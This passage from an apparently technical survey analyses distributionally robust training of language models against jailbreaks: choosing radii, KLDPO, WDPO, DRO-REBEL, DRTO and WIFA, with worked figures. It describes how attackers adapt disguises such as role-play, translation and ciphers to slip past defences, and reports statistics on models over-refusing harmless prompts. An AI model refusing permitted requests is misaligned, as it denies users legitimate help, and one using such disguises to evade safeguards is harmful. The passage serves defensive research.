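Even these distances need checking, because sampling error inflates Wasserstein distances between small, high-dimensional samples. If two halves of the same family are 1.8 apart, an estimate of 2 for a new family is weak evidence that the new family differs.

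The natural rule is to set the radius at a high quantile of the past distances. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does something similar with forecast errors, using a penalty called the pinball loss. For a 90% quantile, the penalty for a radius one unit too small is nine times the penalty for a radius one unit too large. The table shows the results of applying this penalty and some simpler rules to the five distances. It also shows the results without the last family and with that family at distance 20.

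| Rule | Distances 1, 2, 2, 3 | Distances 1, 2, 2, 3, 8 | Distances 1, 2, 2, 3, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 80% quantile | 3 | anything from 3 to 8 | anything from 3 to 20 |
| 90% quantile | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Largest distance | 3 | 8 | 20 |

Every cautious rule depends on the last family. At the 80% level, the penalty is the same for every radius from 3 to 8, so the data aren't enough to decide whether to cover that family.

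A radius of 3 would still offer some protection against a family at distance 8. The ball contains mixtures in which that family has a share of up to 3/8 (37.5%), but it excludes the case where an attacker uses only that family.

Suppose the past and future distances are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could arrive is equally likely. Then, if there are no ties, the largest of the first five distances covers the sixth with probability 5/6, or about 83%, because the largest of all six has a 1/6 chance of arriving last. Using the second-largest instead, perhaps because 8 looks like an outlier, lowers the probability of coverage to 4/6.

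The argument doesn't assume any shape for the distribution, but it requires 19 past families for a 95% chance of covering the next one. A released model will probably face more than one new family. If the radius is the largest of the values from five past families, the chance that it covers all of the next five is only 50%.

How the developer counts families also matters. Splitting translation into ten languages would turn five distances into 14 and seem to raise the coverage to 14/15, but it would add no information about new kinds of attack. The ten translation attacks resemble one another far more than they resemble the next new kind of attack, so the 14 distances and the new attack's distance aren't exchangeable.

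### Attackers who respond to the defence

Attackers test their ideas against the current model and drop the ones that fail, so exchangeability is not a reasonable assumption. The first family on the list only had to defeat a model with little protection, while the sixth will have to defeat one trained with a radius of 8. Even if people keep inventing the same kinds of attack, the ones that become known will tend to be further from the training distribution.

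Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If an attacker can invent ten new families, all exchangeable with the past five, the chance that at least one lies beyond the largest past distance is 10/15, or two-thirds. With 95 new families, the chance is 95%. The model may still refuse an attack from beyond the radius, but the certificate does not cover it.

The order in which the distances arrive can reveal the problem. If the distances 1, 2, 2, 3 and 8 were exchangeable, the chance of them arriving in that non-decreasing order would be 1/60, because five distances with one tied pair have 60 distinguishable orders. A developer who sees this order should suspect that attacks are moving outwards and that 5/6 is too optimistic. Raising the radius after each new family doesn't restore the guarantee, because attackers then search beyond the new radius.

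### Leaving out one family at a time

Distances may also be a poor guide to how well the model copes. A model might refuse the family at distance 8 and comply with one at distance 2. Leave-one-family-out selection tests the model itself:

1. Pick a candidate radius and set one family aside.
2. Train on the other families and compute the robust risk.
3. Check whether the average loss on the family set aside stays below that robust risk.
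4. Repeat for every family and every candidate radius, and keep the smallest radius at which the certificate holds for all of them.

With five families and eight candidate radii, this takes 40 training runs. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a related check on a purchasing problem, choosing the radius by how often the certificate holds instead of by the lowest validation loss. It re-solves the problem at each candidate radius because the certificate may hold at one radius and fail at a larger one. It also keeps the largest candidate from shrinking as the data grows, since more data won't remove a lasting error in the model.

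In that problem, demand never exceeds 1, and at a radius of 1 the cautious solution is to buy the maximum amount every time, so the certificate always holds. A model that refuses everything would also pass the leave-one-family-out test, so the smallest passing radius is a better choice than the largest.

A small family gives a noisy test. With 50 prompts and a loss between 0 and 1, the measured mean loss can be up to 0.17 below the true mean at 95% confidence. The paper makes a similar distinction between a certificate for the mean of a batch and one for the true mean.

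Leaving out families can't show how well it works to set the radius to the largest past distance. If we hold out each of the five families in turn and set the radius to the largest distance among the other four, it covers every family except the one at distance 8. Any five distances with a single largest value would give the same result of four out of five. Testing trained models is more informative, but whether the results apply to the next family still depends on exchangeability.

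### Rules that don't predict the next attack

Gao notes that in practice people often choose the radius by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. With random splits, each held-out part contains the same attack families as the training part. The test then measures protection against sampling error and tends to favour a small radius, since with enough data ERM is already close to optimal for that mixture of families. Holding out whole families instead makes the test relevant to new attacks.

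Zhang and colleagues tuned WARDEN's radius on validation data. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but the tuned radius isn't an estimate of how far attacks will move. DAT has no embedding radius to tune because it limits only the number of attack steps.

Another rule is to decide how much over-refusal on harmless prompts is acceptable, say 10%, and take the largest radius that stays within that limit. The developer can measure over-refusal before release, and attackers can't change the result. But the chosen radius may be far too small for the next attack. It also may not give the lowest ASR of the radii within the limit, since WARDEN's ASR rose again at larger radii. It is better to use the limit only to rule out radii that cause too many refusals, and then choose among the rest by ASR on attack families left out of training.

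Robust satisficing does without a radius. The developer fixes a tolerated average loss $\tau$ and looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that, for every distribution $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \tau + k\,W(Q,P)$$

With $\tau = 0.2$ and $k = 0.05$, the limit is 0.35 for a family at distance 3 and 0.60 for one at distance 8. A DRO certificate with a radius of 3 gives no limit for the second family unless the developer also knows how fast the loss can rise beyond that radius.

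Li and colleagues compare DRO and robust satisficing in a small example. A decision $x$ between 0 and 1 has loss $|1-xz|$, and every training example has $z=1$. For any radius below 1, DRO chooses $x=1$, as ERM does. Above 1, it switches to $x=0$, which ignores the input and always has a loss of 1. Robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 chooses $x=0.4$. Its loss on the training data is 0.6 instead of 0, but if $z$ moves to 3, its loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for ERM and for DRO with a radius below 1.

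Their general bounds favour DRO when the size of the shift is known. When only its direction is known, they can favour robust satisficing if the developer badly underestimates the size. If the developer expects a shift of size 3 and the true size is 8, the part of the bound that depends on the shift is smaller for robust satisficing whenever $k$ is at most 62.5% of the Lipschitz constant $L$.

Attackers are likely to make developers underestimate the size of the shift, and developers don't know its direction in advance either. Robust satisficing still needs a ground cost. Its inequality must hold for every distribution, including those that put all their weight on one prompt, so a single nearby prompt with a very high loss is enough to make $k$ large.

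## Computing the worst case for a language model

After choosing a set and a radius, a developer has to find the worst distribution in the set. This is difficult for language models because text is discrete, the loss isn't convex in the model's parameters, the developer has to repeat the search for every update, and each update uses only a few examples. The small number of examples weakens protection against rare attacks the most.

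### Searching through text

A divergence ball mostly avoids the problem of discrete text, because its adversary only reweights prompts already in the data. A Wasserstein adversary has to find new prompts, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt has about 5 million versions that differ from it in one token and about 12 trillion that differ in two.

The usual solution is to perturb embeddings, as CAT does, and follow the gradient. The number and size of the steps affect how much of the permitted set this explores. In the experiments with fearful and angry texts, Jian and Yang took a single step of size 0.001. The smallest prompt radius they tried allows a perturbation of length 0.014, and one such step reaches that length only if the gradient is longer than 14. With a shorter gradient, the radius has no effect on the perturbation.

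### A loss that isn't convex

For a fixed language model, the average loss $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ is linear in the adversary's weights $q_i$, so the worst weights in a divergence ball are easy to find however complicated the model is. Training then holds those weights fixed and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. That loss is not convex in the model's parameters, so it can have separate valleys, and gradient steps may not reach the lowest point.

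The hard part is minimizing over the parameters, because training may stop where no small change helps even though much better parameters exist elsewhere. ERM has the same problem. With a Wasserstein ball, the adversary's search for a perturbation is also nonconvex, so it can miss the worst one.

Most theorems on robust preference training avoid this by assuming a log-linear policy:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y')}}$$

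Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numerical features of the prompt and the whole answer, and training changes only their weights $\theta$. This assumption makes the DPO loss convex in $\theta$. Fine-tuning a real model also changes the features, so the theorems apply to a much simpler model than the ones in the experiments.

### A new search at every update

In a divergence ball, the adversary's search takes almost no extra compute because it uses only the per-example losses, which training already computes. Sahu and Wells report that their chi-squared version takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations for $n$ examples, in addition to the gradients that any method needs. For a batch of 64, that is a few hundred operations, compared with billions per token for the model itself.

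Each step a Wasserstein adversary takes to optimize a perturbation requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so a ten-step search like CAT's adds about ten such pairs to the one that ERM needs.

Choosing the multiplier $\lambda$ can add another loop. WARDEN can solve for $\lambda$ at every update because changing $\lambda$ only changes how it combines the same losses. In a Wasserstein ball, each value of $\lambda$ has its own worst-case perturbation, so trying ten values takes ten searches. Jian and Yang call this "computationally prohibitive" and fix $\lambda$ in advance, which keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

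### What a small batch misses

Suppose an attack family makes up 1% of the data, and the model fails on every example in that family and on nothing else. Over the whole dataset, a KL adversary with a radius of 0.1 can raise the family's share to 8.1%. But in training, the adversary usually reweights one batch at a time. In a batch of 8, each example starts with a weight of 12.5%, and the same radius lets the adversary raise one of them to about 29%. However, 92% of these batches contain no example from the family, so the adversary can't increase the family's weight in them.

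| Examples in a batch | Batches without the family | Family's highest share, averaged over batches |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 2.3% |
| 64 | 53% | 5.2% |
| Whole dataset | 0% | 8.1% |

If the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the last column is also the average worst-case ASR that a developer would compute from the batches. With batches of 8, that average is 2.3%, while the true worst-case ASR is 8.1%.

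Small batches underestimate the worst-case loss on average, which is called minibatch bias. Adding more batches of the same size doesn't correct it, whereas in ERM the errors in the average loss cancel across batches. When a batch has no examples from the jailbreak family, the adversary also uses its budget on other examples, and may give 29% of the weight to a mislabelled one.

In a 2020 paper on large-scale DRO, Levy and colleagues studied gradient methods that find the worst weights within a batch and then take a step on the weighted loss. They showed that, despite the bias, the number of gradients needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the dataset for chi-squared and CVaR sets. Their guarantee assumes a convex loss.

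Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, applied the same approach to language models with a total-variation ball. Their theorem for log-linear policies requires about $1/\epsilon^2$ updates to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest robust risk, and the number of examples in each update grows slightly faster than $1/\epsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 updates on batches of more than 100,000 examples, before multiplying by any constants. The amount of computation doesn't grow with the dataset, but that is little help to someone with 5,000 harmful prompts, who could use all of them in every update with less computation.

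Their theorem also relies on a bound that doesn't hold for total variation in general. The bound puts the minibatch bias at order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for a batch of $n$ examples. Suppose one example in a million has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. With a radius of 0.2, the adversary can give that example 20% of the weight, so the robust risk is about 0.2. A batch of 10,000 contains the example only 1% of the time, so the average worst case over batches is about 0.002. The bias is almost 0.2, but $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ is only 0.03. Multiplying the bound by a constant can't fix this, because as batches get larger and the example gets rarer, $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ shrinks to zero while the bias can stay near 0.2.

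The chi-squared ball avoids this problem because it limits the weight of rare examples more tightly. At a radius of 0.2, the one-in-a-million example's share can reach 0.045% under chi-squared, 2.2% under KL and 20% under total variation. So the sets that protect most against rare attacks are also the ones estimated least accurately from small batches. KL's advantage over chi-squared for attack families with few examples therefore shrinks when the adversary is limited to small batches.

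If the developer knows the families, a simple remedy is to include all of them in every batch. Jian and Yang do this by drawing a separate small batch from each of their groups.

Another remedy is to fix $\lambda$ and minimize the plain average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. Batches then give unbiased gradients if the method doesn't rescale the weights within each batch to sum to 1. But a few high-loss examples can make those gradients very noisy, and the effective radius changes as the losses shrink.

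### KLDPO and WDPO

Most work on DRO for language models concerns preference training, where each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a KL version of DPO (KLDPO) and a Wasserstein version (WDPO).

KLDPO gives pair $i$ a weight proportional to

$$e^{\ell_i/\tau}$$

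where $\ell_i$ is its DPO loss. The constant $\tau$ plays the part of $\lambda$ in the KL dual, but the developer chooses it directly instead of choosing a radius. All pairs start with the same loss, $\log 2$, and therefore the same weight. As training separates them, a small $\tau$ has a drastic effect. At 0.005, a value Xu and colleagues used for their largest model, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 485 million times its weight. Unless the losses stay almost equal, the update then depends on the single worst pair, which is much closer to robust optimization than to a ball with a modest radius.

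WDPO adds a penalty to the average DPO loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\lVert\nabla_z \ell\rVert_2^2\big]}$$

The gradient $\nabla_z\ell$ measures how fast the loss changes with the input, which for text means its embeddings. A small move $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\nabla_z\ell\cdot\delta$. A 2-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ limits the average squared length of the moves to $\varepsilon^2$, so the adversary does best by moving each input along its own gradient, in proportion to the gradient's length. Suppose two inputs have gradients of length 1 and 3 and the radius is 0.1. The adversary moves them by 0.045 and 0.134, which raises the average loss by about 0.224. This increase is the penalty, and it equals the radius times the root mean square of the gradient lengths.

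The calculation treats the loss as linear near each input. The error from ignoring the loss's curvature grows with the square of the radius, so the penalty matches the Wasserstein problem to within order $1/n$ only if the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Xu and colleagues used radii of 0.005 and 0.01, which equal $1/\sqrt{n}$ for 40,000 and 10,000 examples. Radii this small are suitable for handling sampling error. If the developer keeps a large radius to allow for new attacks, more data doesn't reduce the mismatch between the penalty and the Wasserstein problem.

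The penalty can also vanish where it is most needed, because the gradient of the DPO loss shrinks as the margin grows. If a model ranks the refusal well above the harmful answer on a plain request, the penalty there is close to zero, even if the model complies with the same request in a role-play.

### What the DPO guarantee requires

Xu and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies, the robust parameters $\hat\theta_n$ learned from $n$ pairs approach the parameters $\theta^*$ that robust training would find with unlimited data:

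$$\lVert\hat\theta_n - \theta^*\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{C}{\nu\sqrt{n}}$$

The distance itself shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. For ordinary DPO, four times as many are enough. The constant $C$ depends on the confidence level, the size of the parameters and the DPO constant $\beta$. For KLDPO, it also grows exponentially with the highest possible loss.

The coverage assumption requires the feature differences between the two answers to vary by at least $\nu$ in every direction, under every distribution in the ambiguity set. A distribution with all its weight on one pair has only one difference vector, so it violates the assumption whenever there are two or more features. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover ambiguity sets large enough to contain such a distribution, even though an attacker who keeps sending one successful prompt produces one.

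The theorem needs a lot of data even for small sets. With 100 features of length at most 1, $\nu$ can't exceed 0.04. At 95% confidence, the WDPO bound then needs more than 7 million pairs to be smaller than the greatest possible distance between two permitted parameter vectors. With fewer pairs, the bound excludes nothing. The required number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

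Sahu and Wells also found a gap in the proof by Xu and colleagues, who show that the measured robust risk is close to the true one for parameters fixed in advance, but then apply this result to parameters chosen by training on the same data. This is like judging a model by its score on its own training set. Sahu and Wells close the gap by proving that the two risks are close for all permitted parameters at once. In their version for a related method, the rate in $n$ stays the same, but the error also grows with the number of features.

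### How the DPO versions performed

Citing limited compute, Xu and colleagues ran WDPO on models with up to 3 billion parameters and only KLDPO on a model with 8 billion. WDPO computes the gradient with respect to the inputs and then differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the parameters, which takes extra time and memory. But Sahu and Wells later reported results for WDPO at 8 billion parameters.

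On Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO with $\tau = 0.01$ raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 62% with ordinary DPO to 75%. The score on hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 22%, while the score on MuSR, a reasoning test, fell from 44% to 36%. Jian and Yang trained the same model with ordinary DPO on different preference data, and it scored 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on hard mathematics. The large gains may therefore come mostly from a weak baseline, since KLDPO seems to have prevented damage that Jian and Yang's run avoided without DRO.

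### Three other methods

Mandal and colleagues applied their total-variation method to reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO. They used a general-purpose solver to find the weights for each batch, but sorting the losses would be enough, because the adversary only moves weight from the examples with the lowest losses to the one with the highest.

For a reward model with 2 billion parameters, a radius of 0.2 raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, from 72.3% to 72.9%. Reasoning accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on safety, the category closest to refusal training, went from 81.0% to 80.9%. At a radius of 0.6, safety accuracy fell to 58.2%. At a radius of 1, the adversary can put all the weight on one example per batch, and average accuracy fell to 46.4%, about the same as guessing.

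Their DPO results are harder to explain as robustness. At a radius of 0.8, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.4% on the training dataset's own test set, but by only 1.4 and 2.4 points on two other datasets. Protection against distribution shift should normally reduce accuracy somewhat when there is no shift. The reweighting may instead have helped the model learn difficult pairs sooner.

Sahu and Wells replace DPO with REBEL, in which the model writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model scores both. Training uses least squares to make the change in the answers' relative log-probability match the difference in their scores. Their method, DRO-REBEL, takes the worst case of this squared error over a KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein ball. The error rate given in the previous section, $n^{-1/2}$ before squaring, applies to the KL and Wasserstein versions and matches the rate without DRO.

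The constants may matter more than the rate. For KL, the bound on the squared error contains $e^{2K/\lambda}$, where $K$ is the highest possible loss and $\lambda$ is the lowest permitted coefficient on the KL penalty. If $K$ is 4 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, this factor is nearly 9 million.

The chi-squared version did best in their experiments, though they prove only the slower $n^{-1/4}$ rate for it. They tested 8-billion-parameter models on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Training raised the relative probability of the preferred answer for 72.9% of pairs with DPO, 75.4% with KLDPO, 75.0% with ordinary REBEL and 78.0% with chi-squared DRO-REBEL. Switching from DPO to REBEL helped about as much as adding the KL ball to DPO. The test compares the probabilities of answers already in the dataset, so it doesn't measure whether the model refuses when it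 writes its own answers.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) introduces DRTO, a method that reweights parts of answers instead of whole examples. DRTO splits each answer into at most eight spans, at tokens the model gave a probability below 5%. A KL or chi-squared adversary then gives more weight to the spans with the highest loss. This gives the adversary more items to reweight in each batch, but it adds no prompts, so the adversary still can't give weight to translated prompts if the batch has none.

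DRTO reports that reweighting increased training time by 16 to 17%, from 10 hours without DRO to 11 hours 36 minutes with chi-squared and 11 hours 41 minutes with KL. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 18.0% to 22.4% with chi-squared but only to 18.8% with KL. Each figure comes from a single training run.

A certificate based on DRTO's loss would guarantee little about refusals. The loss comes from reinforcement learning and measures whether a token did better or worse than the model's average in the same context. If a model always complies with a jailbreak, its harmful answers are no worse than its average, so their loss need not be high.

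### The shifts they tested

These experiments, like the TPO experiments described earlier, did not use jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues changed which emotion or quality a reward model favoured, and also ran general benchmarks. Mandal and colleagues switched to other preference datasets. Sahu and Wells did both.

Jin and colleagues came closest to testing a known family of attacks when they translated school mathematics problems into Spanish. The model solved 67.6% of them with KL-DRTO and 66.0% without DRO. But keeping a skill in another language is different from refusing a harmful request in it. Jin and colleagues list the lack of formal guarantees against adversarial safety failures among DRTO's limitations.

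The table compares the methods. Its rates are for the distance between the learned parameters and the parameters that unlimited data would give, and they all assume log-linear policies.

| Method | What the adversary maximizes | Extra cost per update | Largest model | Main theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | DPO loss over weights on pairs | Weights from known losses | 8 billion | Error of order $n^{-1/4}$, with a gap in the proof |
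| WDPO | DPO loss over small moves of the input, approximated by a penalty | Input gradient, then its derivative | 3 billion; 8 billion in later tests by Sahu and Wells | Error of order $n^{-1/4}$, with a gap in the proof |
| Total-variation DPO | DPO loss over weights within a batch | A small optimization problem | 7 billion | Convergence to the lowest robust risk, but the bias bound fails for rare examples |
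| DRO-REBEL | Squared error in relative reward, over KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein balls | Weights from known losses, or an input-gradient penalty for Wasserstein | 8 billion | Error of order $n^{-1/2}$ for KL and Wasserstein |
| DRTO | Reinforcement-learning loss over weights on spans | 16–17% more training time in total | 8 billion | Exact KL worst case within one batch |
| TPO | DPO loss over group shares, prompt embeddings and preference labels | One forward and backward pass per perturbation step | 8 billion | Error of order $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group |

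## Over-refusal as the price of a larger set

A model can always lower its robust risk on harmful prompts by refusing more. If the ambiguity set contains only harmful prompts, a model that refuses everything has zero robust risk at any radius. Only the loss on harmless prompts discourages over-refusal, and that loss is usually a plain average over a fixed list. Increasing the radius makes the worst-case loss on harmful prompts harder to reduce without changing the loss on harmless ones, so training produces a model that refuses more.

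WARDEN (Zhang and colleagues) and DAT (Hu and colleagues) both search for the worst case only among harmful prompts, and both made some models refuse many more harmless prompts.

### Lowering the threshold

Suppose a model gives each prompt a refusal score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones. With a threshold of 2, the model misses 2.3% of harmful prompts and refuses 2.3% of harmless ones.

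Now suppose a disguise can lower the score of any harmful prompt by up to 1. In the worst case, the mean score of harmful prompts falls to 3. To keep misses at 2.3%, the developer has to lower the threshold to 1, and the model then refuses 15.9% of harmless prompts.

| Largest shift of harmful prompts | Threshold | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 15.9% |
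| 1.5 | 0.5 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 | −1 | 84.1% |

Over-refusal rises faster at larger radii. Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.5 adds 4.4 percentage points of over-refusal, while increasing it from 1.5 to 2 adds 19.1. A developer who sees little over-refusal at a small radius can't assume that doubling the radius will only double it.

The table's figures assume a limit on how far each prompt may move, as in a $W_\infty$ ball. Limiting the average movement instead can lead to far more over-refusal. The lowest-scoring 2.3% of harmful prompts have an average score of 1.63. If the average shift over all harmful prompts may be 0.05, an adversary can concentrate the whole shift on those 2.3% and lower their scores by about 2.2 each. Keeping misses at 2.3% then requires a threshold of about −0.57, at which the model refuses 72% of harmless prompts. With a limit of 0.05 on each prompt,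 it would refuse only 2.6%.

### When harmless prompts shift too

Harmless prompts also come in unusual forms, such as fiction and questions in other languages. If these forms can raise a harmless prompt's score by up to 1, a model with a refusal threshold of 1 refuses 50% of harmless prompts in the worst case, up from 15.9% without the increase.

A fixed limit on misses ignores this, because the harmful prompts alone determine the threshold. Suppose the developer instead minimizes the sum of the two worst-case error rates. If harmful scores can fall by $s$ and harmless scores can rise by $h$, the best threshold is halfway between the two worst-case means:

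$$\frac{h + (4-s)}{2} = 2 + \frac{h-s}{2}$$

With $s = 1$ and $h = 0$, the threshold is 1.5 and both error rates are 6.7%. With $s = h = 1$, the threshold goes back up to 2 and both error rates rise to 15.9%. Allowing for harmless shifts stops the threshold from moving towards refusal, but the model misses more harmful prompts than it would at 1.5.

No choice of threshold avoids this conflict. Xie, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, studied tests that decide which of two ambiguity sets an observation's distribution belongs to. The lowest possible sum of worst-case error rates is 1 minus the total variation between the closest pair of distributions, one from each set. In the example with $s = h = 1$, the closest pair has means of 1 and 3 and a total variation of 0.683, so the error rates sum to at least 31.7%. If $s + h = 4$, the sets touch,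 and no test has a lower sum than refusing everything, which has error rates of 0% and 100%.

With a poor ground cost, the sets touch at a small radius. The earlier questions about forging and renewing a passport differ by one word. If each is the centre of a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.3 under edit distance, an adversary can move 30% of each question's probability to the other, and the error rates add up to at least 60%. At a radius of 0.5, they add up to 100%.

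Xie and colleagues also prove that the worst pair of distributions can be built using only examples already in the data. In refusal training, the adversary would turn harmful prompts in the data into harmless ones also in the data, and vice versa. Adding an uncertainty set for harmless prompts therefore doesn't compensate for a distance that doesn't separate them from harmful ones.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous prompts

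Labeling mistakes can also make the two kinds of prompt overlap. Suppose a list of 5,000 harmful prompts includes a harmless question. As long as the model answers it, the loss on that question is high, and a KL adversary can raise its weight as steeply as it did for the lone translation in the earlier example. The model then learns to refuse that question and probably others like it. If the adversary reweights only the harmful list, a harmful prompt in the harmless list gets no such boost, so DRO amplifies only the labeling mistakes that lead to more refusals.

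Some correctly labelled prompts cause similar trouble. *OR-Bench* (2024) is a large benchmark of harmless prompts that models may wrongly refuse, with a subset of about 1,300 hard ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) compared the internal representations of these prompts in two 7-billion-parameter models. The hard prompts lay close to harmful ones, while the full collection, which models rarely refuse, lay close to ordinary harmless ones. A ball growing around the harmful prompts in such a space would reach the hard harmless prompts before the other harmless ones.

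One remedy for mislabelled data is to drop the examples with the highest losses before looking for the worst case. In the COMPAS experiment described earlier, DRO became stable once the hardest examples were removed. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) builds this step into training. In each batch, it drops a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest losses, and applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest.

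The DORO researchers tested their method on CivilComments, where a language model has to recognize toxic online comments. Accuracy on the worst demographic group was 64.6% with ERM, 63.9% with CVaR and 68.0% with the DORO version of CVaR. Over five runs, the 95% intervals for ERM and DORO overlapped. The gain was clearer on CelebA, a face dataset, where the three methods scored 53.9%, 66.4% and 72.2%. On both datasets the researchers used group labels to choose the best model, which a developer facing unknown attack families couldn't do.

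Dropping too much is harmful. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked when DORO dropped 0.5% of examples and fell when it dropped more. The theory has the same trade-off. If DORO drops a share $u$ that is at least the true share of outliers, and the smallest group has a share $a$ of the clean data, then

$$\text{worst-group loss} \;\le\; \max\Big\{3 \times \text{DORO risk},\;\; \frac{3\sigma}{a}\sqrt{\frac{u}{1-u}}\Big\}$$

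where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared loss. For an attack family with 1% of the data and $u = 0.5\%$, the second term is about $21\sigma$. With a loss of 0 or 1, $\sigma$ can be as high as 1, so the bound says nothing.

Small batches make this worse for rare jailbreaks. DORO rounds the number of dropped examples down, so at a drop rate of 0.5% it drops nothing from a batch of 64. The smallest nonzero amount it can drop is one example, or 1.6% of the batch. If a jailbreak family makes up 1% of the data, 72% of the batches that contain it have exactly one example from it. If the model does worst on that family, dropping even one example from such a batch removes the family from it.

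*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* avoids dropping high losses. It uses a Wasserstein set and replaces some of the averages in training with estimates that resist outliers. Its guarantee covers only linear models with convex losses, so it doesn't apply to language models. For refusal training, a simpler option may be to have people check the prompts the adversary weights most heavily. There should be few of them, and a person can tell a mislabelled question from an effective jailbreak.

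### Harmless wording in harmful prompts

Even a correctly labelled harmful prompt contains harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Training a model to refuse this request can also link refusal to the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video".

To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of the cleaned prompts. After training on the harmful prompts alone, it refused all of the cleaned prompts and 96% of loose rewrites that left out some of the original details.

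Adding ordinary harmless data did little to reduce over-refusal. With about 22,000 general instructions in the training mix, the model still refused 99.9% of the hard prompts in OR-Bench and 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. When Xue and colleagues used 248 cleaned prompts instead, these figures fell to 59.2% and 1.0%, but ASR on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. They identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a crude measure, but the differences in over-refusal are far too large for that to explain.

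Disguises can trigger refusals in the same way. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on disguised harmful prompts, but no disguised harmless ones, refused 54.8% of new harmless prompts in similar disguises. Adding disguised harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 2.8%. ASR on new disguised harmful prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.5%, and ASR on a separate set of human-written jailbreaks fell from 44.3% to 16.0%. On XSTest, whose prompts have no disguises, the two models refused similar shares of harmless prompts, 7.2% without the added training prompts and 6.8% with them.

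### The same disguises for harmful and harmless requests

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, turned this idea into a training method called Wrapper-Based Intent-Form Augmentation (WIFA). They took 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests and disguised each in seven ways, for example as part of a novel or as academic research. The target answer first restates the plain request and then gives the model's original response to it. With two undisguised versions of each harmful request, this makes 5,750 examples. Each type of disguise appears with both refusals and helpful answers, so it no longer predicts which is right. (The exact wording sometimes differs between the two, which may leave the model a clue.)

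Training on these examples with SFT made the model refuse too much, so Wu and colleagues developed two further methods. WIFA-Boost adds a second round of training on the harmful examples and the 500 harmless requests in their plain form. A-GCRT instead works on three disguised versions of one request at a time. For each version it computes a refusal score $s$, which measures how strongly the model favours opening words like "I cannot" over ones like "Sure". It then adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

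$$0.3\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(s) + \max\{0,\; 5 - \bar{s}\}\big)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score of the three versions. For a harmless request, $5 + \bar{s}$ replaces $5 - \bar{s}$. Suppose a harmful request gets scores of 6, 4 and −1. The average is 3 and the variance is 8.67, so the penalty is 0.3 × (8.67 + 2) = 3.2. In terms of the threshold example, the variance term reduces how far a disguise can shift the score, and the other term moves the harmful and harmless means apart. If both work, the developer doesn't need to lower the threshold.

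The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The altered harmful requests are SORRY-Bench requests rewritten in five ways, including slang and a simple cipher.

| Training | Qwen: altered harmful requests refused | Qwen: OR-Bench refused | Llama: altered harmful requests refused | Llama: OR-Bench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.1% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 30.9% |
| Plain refusal training | 36.0% | 78.9% | 53.5% | 75.4% |
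| WIFA with SFT only | 63.6% | 69.7% | 41.8% | 67.4% |
| WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.0% | 46.8% | 64.3% |
| A-GCRT | 46.7% | 17.4% | 42.2% | 38.9% |

On Qwen, A-GCRT more than doubled refusals of altered harmful requests and reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.7% to 16.3%. On Llama, over-refusal rose by 8 points on OR-Bench and fell slightly on XSTest. With plain refusal training, Llama refused more altered harmful requests than with any WIFA method, but it also refused three-quarters of the OR-Bench prompts.

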